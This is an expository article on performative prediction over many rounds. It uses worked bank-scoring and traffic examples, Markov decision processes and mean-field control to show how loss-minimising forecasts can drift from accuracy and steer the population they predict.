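# Long-horizon objectives in performative prediction: when optimal forecasting becomes control of the population

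## Predictions that change their targets, and decisions over time

A performative prediction is a prediction that influences the outcomes it is later checked against. For example, a bank that forecasts who will default charges more interest to applicants it rates as risky, and the higher rate makes default more likely, so the forecast tends to fulfil itself. A navigation service that forecasts an empty road sends drivers onto it and fills it, so its forecast tends to defeat itself. A weather forecast is not performative, because it doesn't affect the weather. Machine-learning researchers have studied this feedback as a subject of its own since *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) gave it a mathematical form.

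The performative prediction framework covers a single deployment of a model and the population's response to it. Many real predictors, such as a bank's scoring model, are applied to much the same people year after year, and this year's forecasts help determine what next year's population will be like. Choosing forecasts then becomes a planning problem, for which the standard mathematical model is the Markov decision process. Research on long-horizon objectives in performative prediction combines the two theories to study which forecasts are best when a predictor's losses add up over many rounds, and whether those forecasts are still accurate.

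*Performative Prediction: Past and Future* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023), a survey of the field, traces the problem to the economist Oskar Morgenstern. He argued in 1928 that any economic forecast with enough authority would set off activity that changed the outcome, and concluded that economic theory and statistics alone could not forecast the economy. In 1954 Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, found a partial answer. Let R(p) be the outcome that follows when a forecaster publishes p, with both numbers between 0 and 1. If R is continuous, its graph runs unbroken from the left edge of a square to the right edge, so it must meet the diagonal somewhere. At that point R(p) = p, and the published forecast comes true. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) proves that social events can always be predicted accurately and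 efficiently, however the predictions influence the data. It also shows that the accurate predictions are often undesirable.

### Scoring a forecast that has no influence

Whether a forecaster gains by being accurate depends on the scoring rule. For an event that either happens (Y = 1) or does not (Y = 0), a common choice is the squared error (p − Y)², where p is the forecast probability. Forecasters call this the Brier score, and lower is better. If the event's true probability is q, the expected score is

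E(p − Y)² = q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q).

The term (p − q)² is the penalty for missing the true probability, and it is zero only when p = q. The term q(1 − q) measures the uncertainty of the event itself, so it remains even when the forecast is perfect. It is zero when the outcome is certain and reaches its maximum, 1/4, when q = 1/2.

So the best forecast equals the true probability of the outcomes on which it is scored. Statisticians call a scoring rule with this property strictly proper. The review *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (2025) credits Brier with the 1950 result that squared error, or the Brier score, has this property. Many natural ways to reward forecasters lack it. *Foresight Arena* (2026), a benchmark for AI systems that forecast events on prediction markets, contrasts the Brier score with trading profit. An agent can raise its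 profit by betting heavily on near-certain events, whatever the quality of its predictions, but it cannot improve its expected Brier score by misreporting what it believes.

However, the penalty for a slightly dishonest forecast is very small. *On misconceptions about the Brier score in binary prediction models* (2025) calculates that a forecast that is off by 0.1 worsens the expected score by 0.01. For an event with probability 0.3, the honest forecast scores 0.21 on average, and a forecast of 0.4 scores 0.22. If the event's own probability rises to 0.4 instead, even a perfect forecaster's expected score worsens to 0.24, an increase three times as large. A forecaster who has no influence over q still does best by being honest. Once q depends on p, both terms of the formula depend on the forecast, and strict propriety no longer guarantees that honesty is best.

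### One deployment and one response

Perdomo and colleagues start from the usual set-up of supervised learning. A model θ (the deployed predictor, identified with its parameters) suffers a loss on each case it meets. Risk(θ, d) is its expected loss when the cases come from the distribution d, which stands for the population. Textbook machine learning treats d as fixed. The 2020 framework replaces it with a distribution map D(θ), which gives the population that results from deploying θ. The performative risk of a model is then its expected loss on the population that it has itself brought about:

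PR(θ) = Risk(θ, D(θ)).

The map D(θ) doesn't specify the mechanism by which predictions change the population. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two mechanisms in the bank's case. High scores lead to high interest rates, which cause defaults, and applicants who learn about the model rearrange their finances to get better scores. D(θ) can include the effects of both at once.

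A good model can now mean either a stable one or an optimal one. A stable model θ_S is the best fit to the population it brings about, so a bank that collects fresh data and retrains gets the same model back. In symbols, θ_S minimizes Risk(θ, D(θ_S)) over all θ, with the population held at D(θ_S). An optimal model θ_O minimizes PR(θ) itself, with the population moving as θ moves. An analyst can verify stability with data from one deployment. To verify optimality, as Kehrenberg and colleagues point out, the analyst has to know how every other model would do on the population it would create, and nobody has observed those populations. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable models to echo chambers because a stable model always remains the best fit to the data collected under it, even though some other model may have a lower loss on its own population.

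A stable model may not exist. Perdomo and colleagues give an abstract example that can be read as a route forecast. Suppose a service publishes the probability of a jam. If the forecast is one half or above, every driver stays away and there is no jam; if it is below one half, they all come and there is one. The best forecast for the resulting traffic is zero in the first case and one in the second, so no forecast is the best one for the traffic it produces. When its effect on drivers is taken into account, the optimal forecast is one half, which favours neither outcome and has a squared error of 1/4.

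### A bank with two groups of borrowers

The same authors show how far apart stable and optimal models can lie with a biased coin, and the coin translates directly into a bank. Let half the applicants have weak finances (X = 1) and half strong finances (X = −1). The bank forecasts a default probability of 1/2 + θX, so θ sets how sharply it separates the groups. The true default probability is

1/2 + µX + εθX,

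where µ is the difference that already exists between the groups and ε is the strength with which the forecast fulfils itself through the interest rate. Under squared error the performative risk works out to

PR(θ) = 1/4 − 2µθ + (1 − 2ε)θ².

A stable model has to forecast the rate it causes, so θ = µ + εθ, which gives θ_S = µ/(1 − ε). Setting the slope of PR to zero gives θ_O = µ/(1 − 2ε). The results below use µ = ε = 0.2, which keeps the arithmetic easy but makes the default rates unrealistically high.

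| Model | θ | Forecast for the weaker group | Default rate that follows | Performative risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fitted as if forecasts had no effect | 0.20 | 70% | 74% | 0.1940 |
| Stable | 0.25 | 75% | 75% | 0.1875 |
| Optimal | 0.33 | 83.3% | 76.7% | 0.1833 |

The stronger group's figures mirror these, so under the optimal model the bank forecasts 16.7% for them and sees 23.3%. The optimal model's forecasts are wrong for both groups and exaggerate the difference between them, but it still has the lowest loss in the table.

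The Brier formula explains why. Suppose the bank starts at the stable model and raises the weaker group's forecast by one percentage point, to 76%, while lowering the other group's by the same amount. The weaker group's default rate moves to 75.2%. The forecast is now off by 0.008, which adds 0.000064 to the loss. But defaults have become slightly less uncertain, and the term q(1 − q) falls by about 0.001, some sixteen times as much. For small shifts in the forecast, the inaccuracy penalty grows with the square of the shift, while the benefit of moving the population grows in proportion to it. The bank therefore keeps doing better as it moves away from the stable model, until θ = 1/3, where the added inaccuracy of going further would outweigh the benefit. More of the weaker group default there than under the stable model, and the loss function counts this only as an improvement in predictability.

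Hardt and Mendler-Dünner separate the two routes to a low loss with an identity. If φ is the model now in force and θ its proposed replacement, then

PR(θ) = Risk(θ, D(φ)) + [Risk(θ, D(θ)) − Risk(θ, D(φ))].

Ordinary learning lowers the term outside the brackets by fitting the population as it stands. They use "steering" to mean lowering the bracketed term by moving the population to where loss is smaller.

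The tutorial *Introduction to Performative Prediction* (Mendler-Dünner and Zrnic, 2024) gives an extreme version. In it, µ = 0, so the two groups do not differ initially. The performative risk becomes 0.25 + (1 − 2ε)θ², and the stable model is θ = 0, which forecasts a 50% chance of default for everyone. If ε is between one half and one, the coefficient of θ² is negative and the stable model has the highest performative risk of any. For example, with ε = 0.6, a bank that forecasts certain default for one arbitrary group and certain repayment for the other will see 80% of the first group default and 20% of the second. Its expected loss is 0.20, compared with 0.25 for the stable model, because its forecasts create a difference between the groups and so partly come true.

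Such results require a population that responds strongly. Perdomo and colleagues also prove that all stable and optimal models lie close together if the loss curves upward steeply enough (strong convexity) and neither the loss nor the population changes too abruptly. In the two-group bank, cutting ε from 0.2 to 0.02 brings the stable θ to 0.204 and the optimal one to 0.208, a difference that a lender would struggle to detect. The theorem applies to a single round, however, and does not cover a small effect that accumulates from one round to the next.

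### Decisions whose effects last

In the 2020 framework, a model must induce the same distribution whenever it is deployed, so the effects of successive deployments cannot accumulate. Kehrenberg and colleagues observe that this amounts to waiting for the population to settle after each deployment. Traffic may settle within hours of a new route forecast, but loan applicants may need years to work out how a scoring model treats them. A bank that retrains annually would keep meeting applicants who are still adjusting to an earlier model. Later work therefore lets the next population depend on both the present one and the model, through a rule called a transition map.

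A Markov decision process is the general model of decisions whose effects last. In each round, a decision-maker finds the world in some state s, picks an action a and incurs a cost c(s, a). A transition rule P(s′ | s, a) then gives the probability of each possible next state s′. A policy is a rule for picking the action in every state. Like most writing on the subject, *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Chi and colleagues, 2026) uses rewards to be maximized, and a cost is a reward with its sign reversed. Costs suit forecasting better because forecasters already measure performance by losses.

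The textbook chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes* illustrates the elements with a robot that collects empty cans. Its state is its battery level, high or low, and its actions are to search, to wait for someone to bring a can, or to recharge. Searching finds the most cans but drains the battery, and if the battery runs out, the robot has to be rescued and receives a penalty. A robot that considers only the next can will neglect recharging, because recharging never yields a can in the same round.

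"Markov" means that, given the present state and action, the earlier history makes no difference to what comes next. The chapter treats this as a requirement on how the modeller describes the state, which must include everything about the past that still matters for the future. If last year's interest rates still affect a bank's borrowers, for example, the state must include more than this year's average income.

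It remains to add up the costs. The usual objective multiplies each later round's cost once more by a discount factor γ, a number from 0 up to but not including 1 when the rounds never end. The value of a policy π from state s is the expected total

V^π(s) = E[c₀ + γc₁ + γ²c₂ + …],

where c₀ is the cost of the present round, c₁ that of the next, and so on. Everything after the present round is itself a discounted total that starts one round later, so the lowest achievable total V* satisfies Bellman's equation:

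V*(s) = min over a of { c(s, a) + γ E[V*(s′)] }.

A planner judges an action by its immediate loss plus the discounted value of the state it leads to. Chen and colleagues note that at least one deterministic policy is optimal from every starting state, so a planner loses nothing by following a fixed rule when a problem of this kind is fully known.

The effective horizon, 1/(1 − γ), indicates how many rounds matter substantially to such an objective. It equals the discounted sum of a loss of 1 in every round, which is 10 rounds for γ = 0.9 and 100 rounds for γ = 0.99. Rounds beyond the horizon still count. With γ = 0.9, those after the tenth carry about 35% of the total weight, and the weight on a loss halves about every seven rounds. At γ = 0, only the present round counts, and the decision-maker is called myopic.

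Lengthening an agent's horizon can reverse its decision, and lengthening it further can reverse the decision back. *Adaptive Multi-Horizon Reinforcement Learning* (2026) includes a branch with rewards of 0, then 50, then −50, for a discounted total of 50γ − 50γ². That branch is better than a certain immediate reward of 5 only when the discount factor γ is between about 0.11 and 0.89. Below that range, the agent discounts the 50 too heavily to wait for it, and above it, the subsequent loss cancels too much of the gain.

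The horizon makes no difference, however, when each action affects only the loss in its own round, because minimizing each round's loss separately also minimizes the total. Ordinary forecasting meets this condition because the forecast doesn't change the outcome, and under the Brier score honest forecasts are optimal for every γ. Performative prediction without memory also meets it. If D(θ) depends only on the currently deployed model and the bank scores each model after the population has responded, the best plan is to deploy θ_O in every round, whatever the bank's horizon.

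Suppose the borrowers carry something over from one round to the next, so that this year's defaults depend on last year's forecasts as well as this year's. We can no longer treat the rounds separately. When the loss is summed over rounds, a forecast that scores poorly this year may make up for it by reducing the loss in later years. A predictor that departs from the current round's best forecast for that reason is steering in a stronger sense than the one-round identity captures.

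## Treating the population as the state of a decision process

To plan for borrowers who carry something over from year to year, a bank needs a rule for how each year's population follows from the last. Brown, Hod and Kalemaj (2022), in *Performative Prediction in a Stateful World*, introduced such a rule, the transition map. If the population was d in the previous round and the institution now deploys the model θ, the next population is

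d′ = Tr(d, θ).

In each round the institution publishes θ, the population moves from d to d′, and the institution observes d′ and incurs the loss Risk(θ, d′). Brown and colleagues assume that the population follows a fixed, deterministic rule Tr, which the institution doesn't know at the outset, whereas theorists of online learning often assume an opponent who picks whatever distribution hurts the learner most. The 2020 framework is the special case in which Tr ignores d, so that Tr(d, θ) = D(θ).

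These are the parts of a Markov decision process. The state is the population d, the action is the model θ, the transition rule is Tr, and the cost of a round is Risk(θ, Tr(d, θ)). Bellman's equation becomes

V*(d) = min over θ of { Risk(θ, d′) + γV*(d′) }, where d′ = Tr(d, θ).

The state is the joint distribution of income, debt and repayment among the applicants. The action is a model, which fixes the forecasts for all of them. A policy picks a model for each population the bank might face. Annual retraining is a policy that always picks the model that best fits last year's population. Brown and colleagues mostly study that policy and do not solve Bellman's equation. They regard performative prediction as a special case of reinforcement learning, and ask when simple retraining works well enough to make its heavier methods unnecessary.

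### Three kinds of memory

The transition map can describe very different populations, and Brown and colleagues give three examples. One is a population of k equal groups that hear about new models at different speeds. Group 1 responds to the current model, group 2 to the previous one, and group k to the one from k − 1 rounds ago. Writing d¹, …, dᵏ for the groups' distributions,

Tr((d¹, …, dᵏ), θ) = (D(θ), d¹, …, dᵏ⁻¹).

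Every round, each group takes on the distribution that the next faster group had a round earlier. The state therefore contains only the responses to the last k models. Brown and colleagues simulated three such groups with identical copies of a credit data set of 18,357 people, so that the groups differed only in their delay. When a bank retrained its model every round, the fastest group received 2.37% more favourable predictions than the slowest over the first ten rounds.

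In the geometric decay example, the population is a blend of its old self and its full response to the current model:

Tr(d, θ) = (1 − δ)d + δD(θ).

The number δ, between 0 and 1, is the weight of the new response. A model deployed s rounds ago has weight δ(1 − δ)ˢ. With δ = 0.25, the current model accounts for 25% of the population, the previous one for about 19%, and the one from ten rounds ago for 1.4%. Old models never lose their influence entirely, but the state contains only the blend. A planner cannot tell which models produced it, and doesn't need to, because past models affect the future only through the current blend.

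The third example, Markov transitions, follows people as they move between categories. Each model θ has a matrix A_θ of the probabilities of moving from one category to another, and Tr(d, θ) = A_θd. Suppose 20% of a bank's borrowers are behind on their payments. Under a strict model, 10% of the borrowers in good standing fall behind each year and 20% of those behind catch up, so next year 24% are behind. Under a lenient model, these rates are 5% and 40%, so next year only 16% are behind. The state records only the share of people in each category, not how they got there. If borrowers who have fallen behind twice recover more slowly than others, the modeller has to put them in a separate category.

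Geometric decay is a Markov transition in which each person stays the same with probability 1 − δ and otherwise takes on new characteristics drawn from D(θ). With δ = 0.25, a quarter of the people respond fully and the rest not at all. Kehrenberg and colleagues describe a different gradual response, in which every applicant can change their finances only by a limited amount per round. The two responses may produce the same average, but they lead to different distributions and need different transition maps.

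### Why the cost depends on the population

Kehrenberg and colleagues also describe this set-up as a Markov decision process, but they give the cost of a round as the performative risk PR(θ). That is correct only for a population without memory, because PR(θ) is the loss once the population has finished responding to θ. When the population has memory, the loss in each round depends on how far the response has progressed.

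The two-group bank with µ = ε = 0.2 shows the difference when its applicants respond by geometric decay with δ = 0.25. The bank has so far forecast a 50% default rate for everyone, and 70% of the weaker group have defaulted. It then deploys the stable model, which forecasts 75% for that group, and leaves it in place.

| Round after deployment | Default rate in the weaker group | Loss in that round |
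|---|---|---|
| 1 | 71.25% | 0.2063 |
| 2 | 72.19% | 0.2016 |
| 3 | 72.89% | 0.1980 |
| Eventually | 75% | 0.1875 |

PR(θ) is 0.1875 in every row because the model doesn't change, but the bank's actual loss only approaches that value. Using PR(θ) as the loss would also remove any reason to plan, because PR(θ), unlike the actual loss Risk(θ, Tr(d, θ)), doesn't depend on d, the population that the bank inherits.

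### Scoring before or after the response

Brown and colleagues measure each round's loss after the population has responded to that round's model. One can also measure the loss before the population responds, which gives Risk(θ, d). *Mean Field Reinforcement Learning* (Carmona and Laurière, 2026), a monograph on controlling large populations, uses this order. Both losses are functions of the state and the action, so either order gives a valid decision process.

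Whether the loss is measured before or after the population responds depends on when the outcomes become fixed. A bank that sets interest rates by its forecasts and then counts defaults on those loans measures its loss after the response. A credit bureau that checks its scores against existing loans, whose terms are already fixed, measures its loss before the response, because the scores influence only the next loans.

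This choice determines whether a forecast can affect its own score. In the bank example above, the weaker group's default rate is 70% just before the bank deploys a new model. If the bank measures its loss before the group responds, 70% is the best forecast for that round. The only reason to forecast anything else would be to influence later rounds, which is steering.

If the bank measures its loss after the response, a forecast of p leads to a default rate of 0.675 + 0.05p. A forecast of about 71.1% would be accurate, but a forecast of 72.2% has the lowest current-round loss, even though it exceeds the resulting default rate by about 1.1 percentage points. It scores slightly better because it makes defaults more predictable, as in the one-round problem. So even a completely short-sighted bank, with γ = 0, slightly overstates the default rate. A bank that measures its loss this way is steering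 only if it departs from 72.2% for the sake of later rounds. Inaccurate forecasts are therefore evidence of long-term planning only when the observer knows whether the bank measures its loss before or after the response and has calculated the short-sighted optimum for that case.

### What the state has to contain

For Bellman's equation to hold, the present population and the model deployed must determine the next population, or at least its probabilities. The overall distribution of applicants is not always enough for this. Suppose applicants fall into two equal groups, one responding to the current model and the other to the previous one. A group responding to model A has a default rate of 10%, and a group responding to model B has a rate of 20%. A bank that deployed A and then B now sees an overall rate of 15%, and so does a bank that deployed B and then A. If both deploy A next, the first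 bank sees 15% again, while the second sees 10%, so the overall rate and the chosen model don't determine the next rate. Recording each group's distribution separately solves the problem.

The state can sometimes be just a few numbers. *Evolutionary Prediction Games* (2025) describes a population of K groups whose characteristics stay fixed, while their shares of the population change depending on how accurate the model is for each group. The K shares then serve as the state, and the model affects the transition only through its K accuracies. A planner would still have to estimate the shares from samples.

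Populations also change for reasons unrelated to forecasts. For example, a recession raises defaults whatever the bank predicts. *Partially Performative Prediction* (2026) points out that earlier models with memory omit such influences, because they assume that the history of deployments fully determines the environment. A planner can account for a seasonal pattern by adding the date to the state, and Brown and colleagues mention that their transition map can encode time. For a slow-moving influence such as unemployment, the planner must add its current level. Shocks that are independent across rounds require no addition to the state, but they make the next population random, so Bellman's equation must average over the possible next populations.

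*The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) allows the population to depend in any way on all the models deployed so far. The bank could take the whole history of models as the state, which would satisfy the Markov property if nothing else influenced the population. But no history occurs twice, so the bank could never return to a state in which it had already tried a model. To plan, the bank needs a much shorter summary of the history that still determines how the population will respond to future models.

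### Distributions as states in mean-field control

Mean-field control already provides a theory of decision processes whose states are distributions. It concerns a planner who directs a very large number of similar individuals for their common good. *Mean Field Markov Decision Processes* (Bäuerle, 2021) starts with N people and a full state that lists each person's condition. If the rewards and transitions treat everyone alike, swapping two people makes no difference to the problem, so the planner needs to know only how many people are in each condition. Bäuerle proves that the planner can achieve exactly the same value with these counts, which describe the population's distribution, as with the full list.

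Her example has five people on the three corners of a triangle. If two are at the first corner, one at the second and two at the third, the state is (2/5, 1/5, 2/5). There are 243 possible lists of the five people's positions but only 21 sets of counts. For a hundred people there are about 5 × 10⁴⁷ lists and 5,151 sets of counts.

As N grows, independent random changes in individuals average out. In the limit, the distribution moves deterministically, as in Brown and colleagues' transition map, unless a shock affects everyone at once. Carmona and Laurière include such shocks and give Bellman's equation for the resulting process. They show that each time the equation is applied to a guess at the value function, it multiplies the largest error by at most γ, whatever the initial guess. Reducing the error to a tenth takes at most 22 repetitions when γ = 0.9 and 230 when γ = 0.99. If the possible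 conditions and actions form compact sets and the rules are continuous, there is also an optimal policy that is deterministic and the same in every round.

The counts must include everything about people that affects how they respond. Li and Wai (2021), in *State Dependent Performative Prediction with Stochastic Approximation*, describe loan applicants who gradually adjust their finances to suit the bank's model. In each round, randomly selected applicants learn the current model and move a step towards their best responses to it. An applicant's best response depends on their original finances, so Li and Wai take the data of every applicant as the state. A distribution could replace this list only if it counted combinations of original and present finances, because two people with the same income today may have different best responses.

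A mean-field planner also has more control than a forecaster. The planner can assign different actions to people in different conditions, while the bank can only choose a model and must accept the response. In one case Bäuerle covers, people do not affect one another and there are no common shocks, so the planner does not need to know the distribution. The population's value is then the average of the individuals' values, and the best action for each person does not depend on the rest of the population. A bank whose model could set each applicant's forecast independently would be in a similar position. Real models have limited flexibility, so improving the forecasts for one group often worsens them for another, and the best model then depends on how many people are in each group.

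### People who anticipate the next model

In all these examples people respond to present and past models. If they also respond to models they expect in the future, the current population is no longer a sufficient state. Suppose a bank announces that next year's model will penalize applicants with more than two credit cards. Some people close their extra accounts this year, while the old model is still in force. Without the announcement they would have kept those accounts, even though the current population d and model θ would have been the same. The next population therefore depends on the announcement as well as on d and θ.

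Economists met this problem in the 1970s, when many hoped to manage inflation and unemployment with the methods engineers use to control machines. Kydland and Prescott (1977), in *Rules Rather than Discretion*, argued that those methods work only if outcomes depend on the current state and on current and past policy. They described economic planning as "a game against rational economic agents" because people who choose where to live or how much to save also consider what the government will do later.

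One of their examples is a flood plain where it would be best if nobody built. Once houses stand there, the best policy is to protect them with dams and levees. People who know this build houses, and the government then builds the levees. If they were sure the government would refuse, they would stay away. Both cases start from the same state, an empty plain where the government has done nothing, but what happens next depends on the policy people expect.

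Kydland and Prescott express the difficulty in a model with two periods. Let S be the planner's objective, x₁ and x₂ what people do in the two periods, and π₂ the policy in the second. When the second period arrives, x₁ is already in the past. A planner who then chooses the best available policy leaves out the term

(∂x₁/∂π₂) · [∂S/∂x₁ + (∂S/∂x₂)(∂x₂/∂x₁)].

The factor outside the brackets is the effect of the later policy on people's earlier decisions, and the brackets contain the value of changing those decisions. If people respond only to present and past policies, the outside factor is zero and the planner loses nothing by reconsidering each period. Otherwise the planner can usually do better by committing to a policy in advance, but will later be tempted to abandon it.

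A longer horizon does not remove this problem. Kydland and Prescott stress that their planner considers how each decision affects the entire future. They also found that, for one class of rules, the best rule depended on the starting conditions, whereas in an ordinary Markov decision process a single policy can be optimal from every starting state.

The same issue arises when algorithms assess people repeatedly. *Stateful Strategic Regression* (Harris, Heidari and Wu, 2021) studies an assessor who announces the scoring rules for T rounds in advance. The person being assessed then chooses how much effort to put into each activity in each round to maximize their total score. Some of the effort accumulates. For example, copying homework answers improves one grade, while studying also improves later ones. In the paper's example, no rule can induce the student to study if there is only one round,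 but the assessor can induce more studying with more rounds. The student's effort today depends on the rules announced for later rounds, so today's rule and the student's present knowledge do not determine the next state. The assessor wants to encourage certain kinds of effort, not to make accurate predictions, but a forecaster facing such students would have the same difficulty defining a transition map.

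One answer is to add people's expectations to the state. If people form expectations mechanically, for instance by assuming that next year's model will resemble the average of the last three, their expectations depend only on the past. Kydland and Prescott accept that control theory would then apply to this enlarged state. But they doubt that people behave this way, because a change of government alters expectations immediately, before the new government has done anything.

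Economists can recover something like Bellman's equation even when people reason about the planner's intentions. In *Recursive Contracts*, Marcet and Marimon (2019) add a variable that summarizes the planner's earlier commitments. For the bank, the state would be the population plus the bank's promises about future models. This helps only if the bank keeps those promises. *Stackelberg Plans*, a QuantEcon lecture, computes a plan for a leader who commits permanently at the start, knowing that followers will act on the whole plan. Harris and colleagues solve their assessment problem as a leader-follower game of this type.

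A bank that cannot commit to its future decisions plays a game with its future self. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott's Contribution to Dynamic Macroeconomics* (2004) describes one solution, the Markov-perfect equilibrium. In this equilibrium, everyone expects the bank to follow a certain rule in future, and given that expectation, the bank has no reason to depart from the rule now. The present population can then still serve as the state, but the transition map holds only for the policy that people expect, so the map changes with the policy.

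Kydland and Prescott argue that control theory fails even if people can only partly predict future policy. Chatelain and Ralf (2020), in *How Macroeconomists Lost Control of Stabilization Policy*, consider the argument overstated and regret that economists gave up control methods because of it. The strength of the objection depends on the population. A transition map should describe drivers choosing a route home well, because they have no reason to think about next year's navigation model. The objection is more serious for people who plan to apply for a mortgage in three years, since they have good reason to consider how banks will score applicants by then. Brown and colleagues acknowledge that there is no clear way to verify in practice that a fixed, deterministic transition map exists, and they advise readers to treat their guarantees as conditional statements.

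## From one-step risk to cumulative and long-run risk

With a transition map, a bank can calculate the loss in each round for any sequence of models. To choose between sequences, it also needs a rule for combining those losses into one number. *SPRINT-SVRG* (Xie, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) contrasts performative prediction, which looks for an equilibrium between a model and its population, with optimal control, which minimizes a cumulative loss. That contrast largely disappears once the population has memory and the bank adds up its losses.

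### Four objectives

Let L₁, L₂, … be the losses in successive rounds, each scored after the population's response. There are four common ways to judge them.

| Objective | Definition | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Finite sum | L₁ + L₂ + … + L_T | Everything after round T |
| Discounted sum | L₁ + γL₂ + γ²L₃ + … | Most of what happens beyond the effective horizon |
| Long-run average | The limit of (L₁ + … + L_T)/T as T grows | Any finite stretch of rounds, however costly |
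| Long-run loss of one model | Risk(θ, d_θ), where d_θ is the population that θ eventually produces | The whole transition to d_θ, and every plan that changes models |

Brown and colleagues define optimality by the long-run loss of a single model, which Izzo, Ying and Zou (2021) call the long-term performative loss and try to minimize in *How to Learn when Data Gradually Reacts to Your Model*. Brown and colleagues think an institution that knew the transition map could reasonably deploy, in every round, the model that minimizes this loss. Kehrenberg and colleagues point out that in reinforcement learning terms this means repeating a single action forever.

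The long-run loss makes sense only if the population settles. Brown and colleagues guarantee this by limiting sensitivity, requiring that the distance between any two populations facing the same model shrink by at least a fixed proportion every round. All starting populations then converge to the same d_θ. Without such a limit, a population can "thrash" between two distributions even though the model never changes. The long-run average loss may still exist. For example, a loss that alternates between 0.1 and 0.3 averages 0.2. The sensitivity limit is stricter than necessary, since the population of k groups with different delays violates it but still settles after k rounds. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* notes that if the population may depend on past models in any way at all, its distributions may not converge, regardless of which models the institution deploys.

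Summing losses forever without discounting raises a different problem, because the total is usually infinite. *Turnpike Properties in Optimal Control* (Faulwasser and Grüne, 2020) describes the usual remedy of subtracting the best steady state's loss from each round's loss. The remaining sum is the extra loss incurred in reaching that steady state.

The two-group bank example shows how much the best forecast can vary with the objective. The bank's applicants respond by geometric decay with δ = 0.25, and 70% of the weaker group default at the start. If the bank must pick one forecast for that group and keep it, the best choice is 72.2% for a single round, 78.0% for the sum of ten rounds, 78.9% for a discounted sum with γ = 0.9, and 83.3% for both long-run objectives. In the first round, a forecast of 83.3% has a loss of 0.217, compared with 0.206 for a forecast of 72.2%, but the long-run objectives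 give no weight to this early difference.

The bank also can't measure a model's long-run loss by deploying it once. With the stable model, for example, the loss takes twelve rounds to come within 0.001 of its eventual value. Izzo and colleagues compare the added difficulty to the gap between bandit problems, in which each action has an unknown average payoff, and Markov decision processes.

### Bellman's equation and its derivative

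For the discounted sum, Bellman's equation adds this round's loss to the discounted value of the population that the model leaves behind, d′ = Tr(d, θ):

V(d) = min over θ of { Risk(θ, d′) + γV(d′) }.

For a finite sum, the value also depends on how many rounds remain. In *Online Performative Decision Making with Latent Distribution States*, Chen and Hanasusanto set the value after the last round to zero and work backwards. They use rewards rather than losses and score each action before the population moves.

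To see what drives the choice of model, suppose a single number q describes the population, such as the weaker group's default rate. Izzo and colleagues do the same with a vector of parameters. Differentiating the expression in braces with respect to θ gives

∂Risk/∂θ + (∂q′/∂θ)(∂Risk/∂q′) + γ(∂q′/∂θ)V′(q′).

These terms measure fit, present influence and future influence. Fit is the change in loss if the population stayed where it was, and ordinary training drives it to zero. Present influence is the change in this round's loss because the model moves the population. Future influence is the change in all later losses for the same reason. The three add up to zero at the best model, unless that model lies at the edge of the permitted range. A forecaster that takes future influence into account faces a control problem, because it will accept a higher loss now to move the population to where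 later losses are lower.

In the bank, a forecast of p moves the weaker group's default rate from q to q′ = 0.15 + 0.75q + 0.05p. The three terms are then

2(p − q′) + 0.05(1 − 2p) + 0.05γV′(q′).

It remains to find V′, the value of a small change in the default rate. Faulwasser and Grüne's optimality conditions calculate such values backwards: a change in today's state matters through this round's cost and through the next state. For the bank, with discounting added, the rule is

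V′(q) = 0.75[(1 − 2p) + γV′(q′)].

Each further round multiplies the effect of today's forecast by 0.75, because the population partly forgets it, and by γ, because the bank discounts it. Once the bank's forecast has settled, its future influence is 0.75γ/(1 − 0.75γ) times its present influence. This ratio is zero for γ = 0, about 2.1 for γ = 0.9, and never more than 3. The forecast settles at 76.7% for γ = 0, at 81.0% for γ = 0.9, and close to 83.3% as γ approaches 1, compared with 75% for the stable model.

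The derivatives show why the 83.3% forecast also minimizes the long-run loss of a single model. Izzo and colleagues derive how the settled population changes with the model. In one dimension, the rate of change is (∂q′/∂θ)/(1 − ∂q′/∂q), which for the bank is 0.05/0.25 = 0.2, so an effect of 0.05 in one round accumulates to 0.2. Their gradient of the long-run loss has two terms, one for fit and one for influence on the settled population. As γ approaches 1, the sum of the bank's present and future influence approaches the second term.

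The benefit of planning for future influence depends on the population. Chen and Hanasusanto tested this for pricing, using a simulator calibrated with supermarket scanner data. The simulated shoppers remember past prices and buy less when the current price is above what they are used to, so a discount today reduces what they will pay later. Over 100 weeks, a seller who planned for this effect earned 10.8% more expected profit than one who maximized each week's profit, and did better in 36 of 39 cases. Chen and Hanasusanto selected these cases because remembered prices appeared to matter in them, so the figure can't be generalized to all supermarkets. It also measures profit, and a forecaster's gain could be much smaller.

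### Why planning requires memory

Future influence vanishes when γ = 0. It also vanishes for every other γ if the population has no memory and the institution scores its model after the response. In that case d′ = D(θ), whatever d was, and Bellman's equation reads

V(d) = min over θ of { Risk(θ, D(θ)) + γV(D(θ)) }.

The right-hand side does not contain d, so V is the same number v for every population, and the equation becomes v = min PR(θ) + γv. The solution is v = PR(θ_O)/(1 − γ), which the institution achieves by deploying the optimal model θ_O in every round. A finite sum likewise splits into T identical one-round problems. Each model still influences the population in the round when it is deployed, so the institution still prefers θ_O to a stable model, but a longer horizon does not change which model it deploys.

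This result no longer holds if the institution scores its model before the population responds. The loss in round t is then Risk(θₜ, D(θₜ₋₁)), so the institution scores each model on data determined by the previous one. This makes planning worthwhile even if the population responds fully to the latest model and forgets all earlier ones. If the two-group bank's applicants responded in this way, a short-sighted bank would settle at the stable forecast of 75%. A bank with discount factor γ = 0.9 would settle at 82.3%, and as γ approached 1 the forecast would approach the optimal 83.3%.

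So multi-step planning needs today's model to affect the loss in a later round, and memory in the population is not enough to ensure that. Borrowers may carry their debts from year to year, but if the bank's forecasts do not affect those debts, ∂q′/∂θ is zero and both influence terms disappear.

### Fixed models and policies that react

A policy that chooses each model based on the current state of the population can do better than any fixed model, sometimes by a wide margin. In the earlier route example, drivers stay away when the forecast is one half or above and otherwise come. Suppose they respond to yesterday's forecast instead of today's. If the service forecast a clear road yesterday, there will be a jam today, so it forecasts a jam. Tomorrow the drivers will stay away, so it forecasts a clear road. By alternating, the service has a loss of zero every day, while the best fixed forecast,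 one half, has a loss of 0.25.

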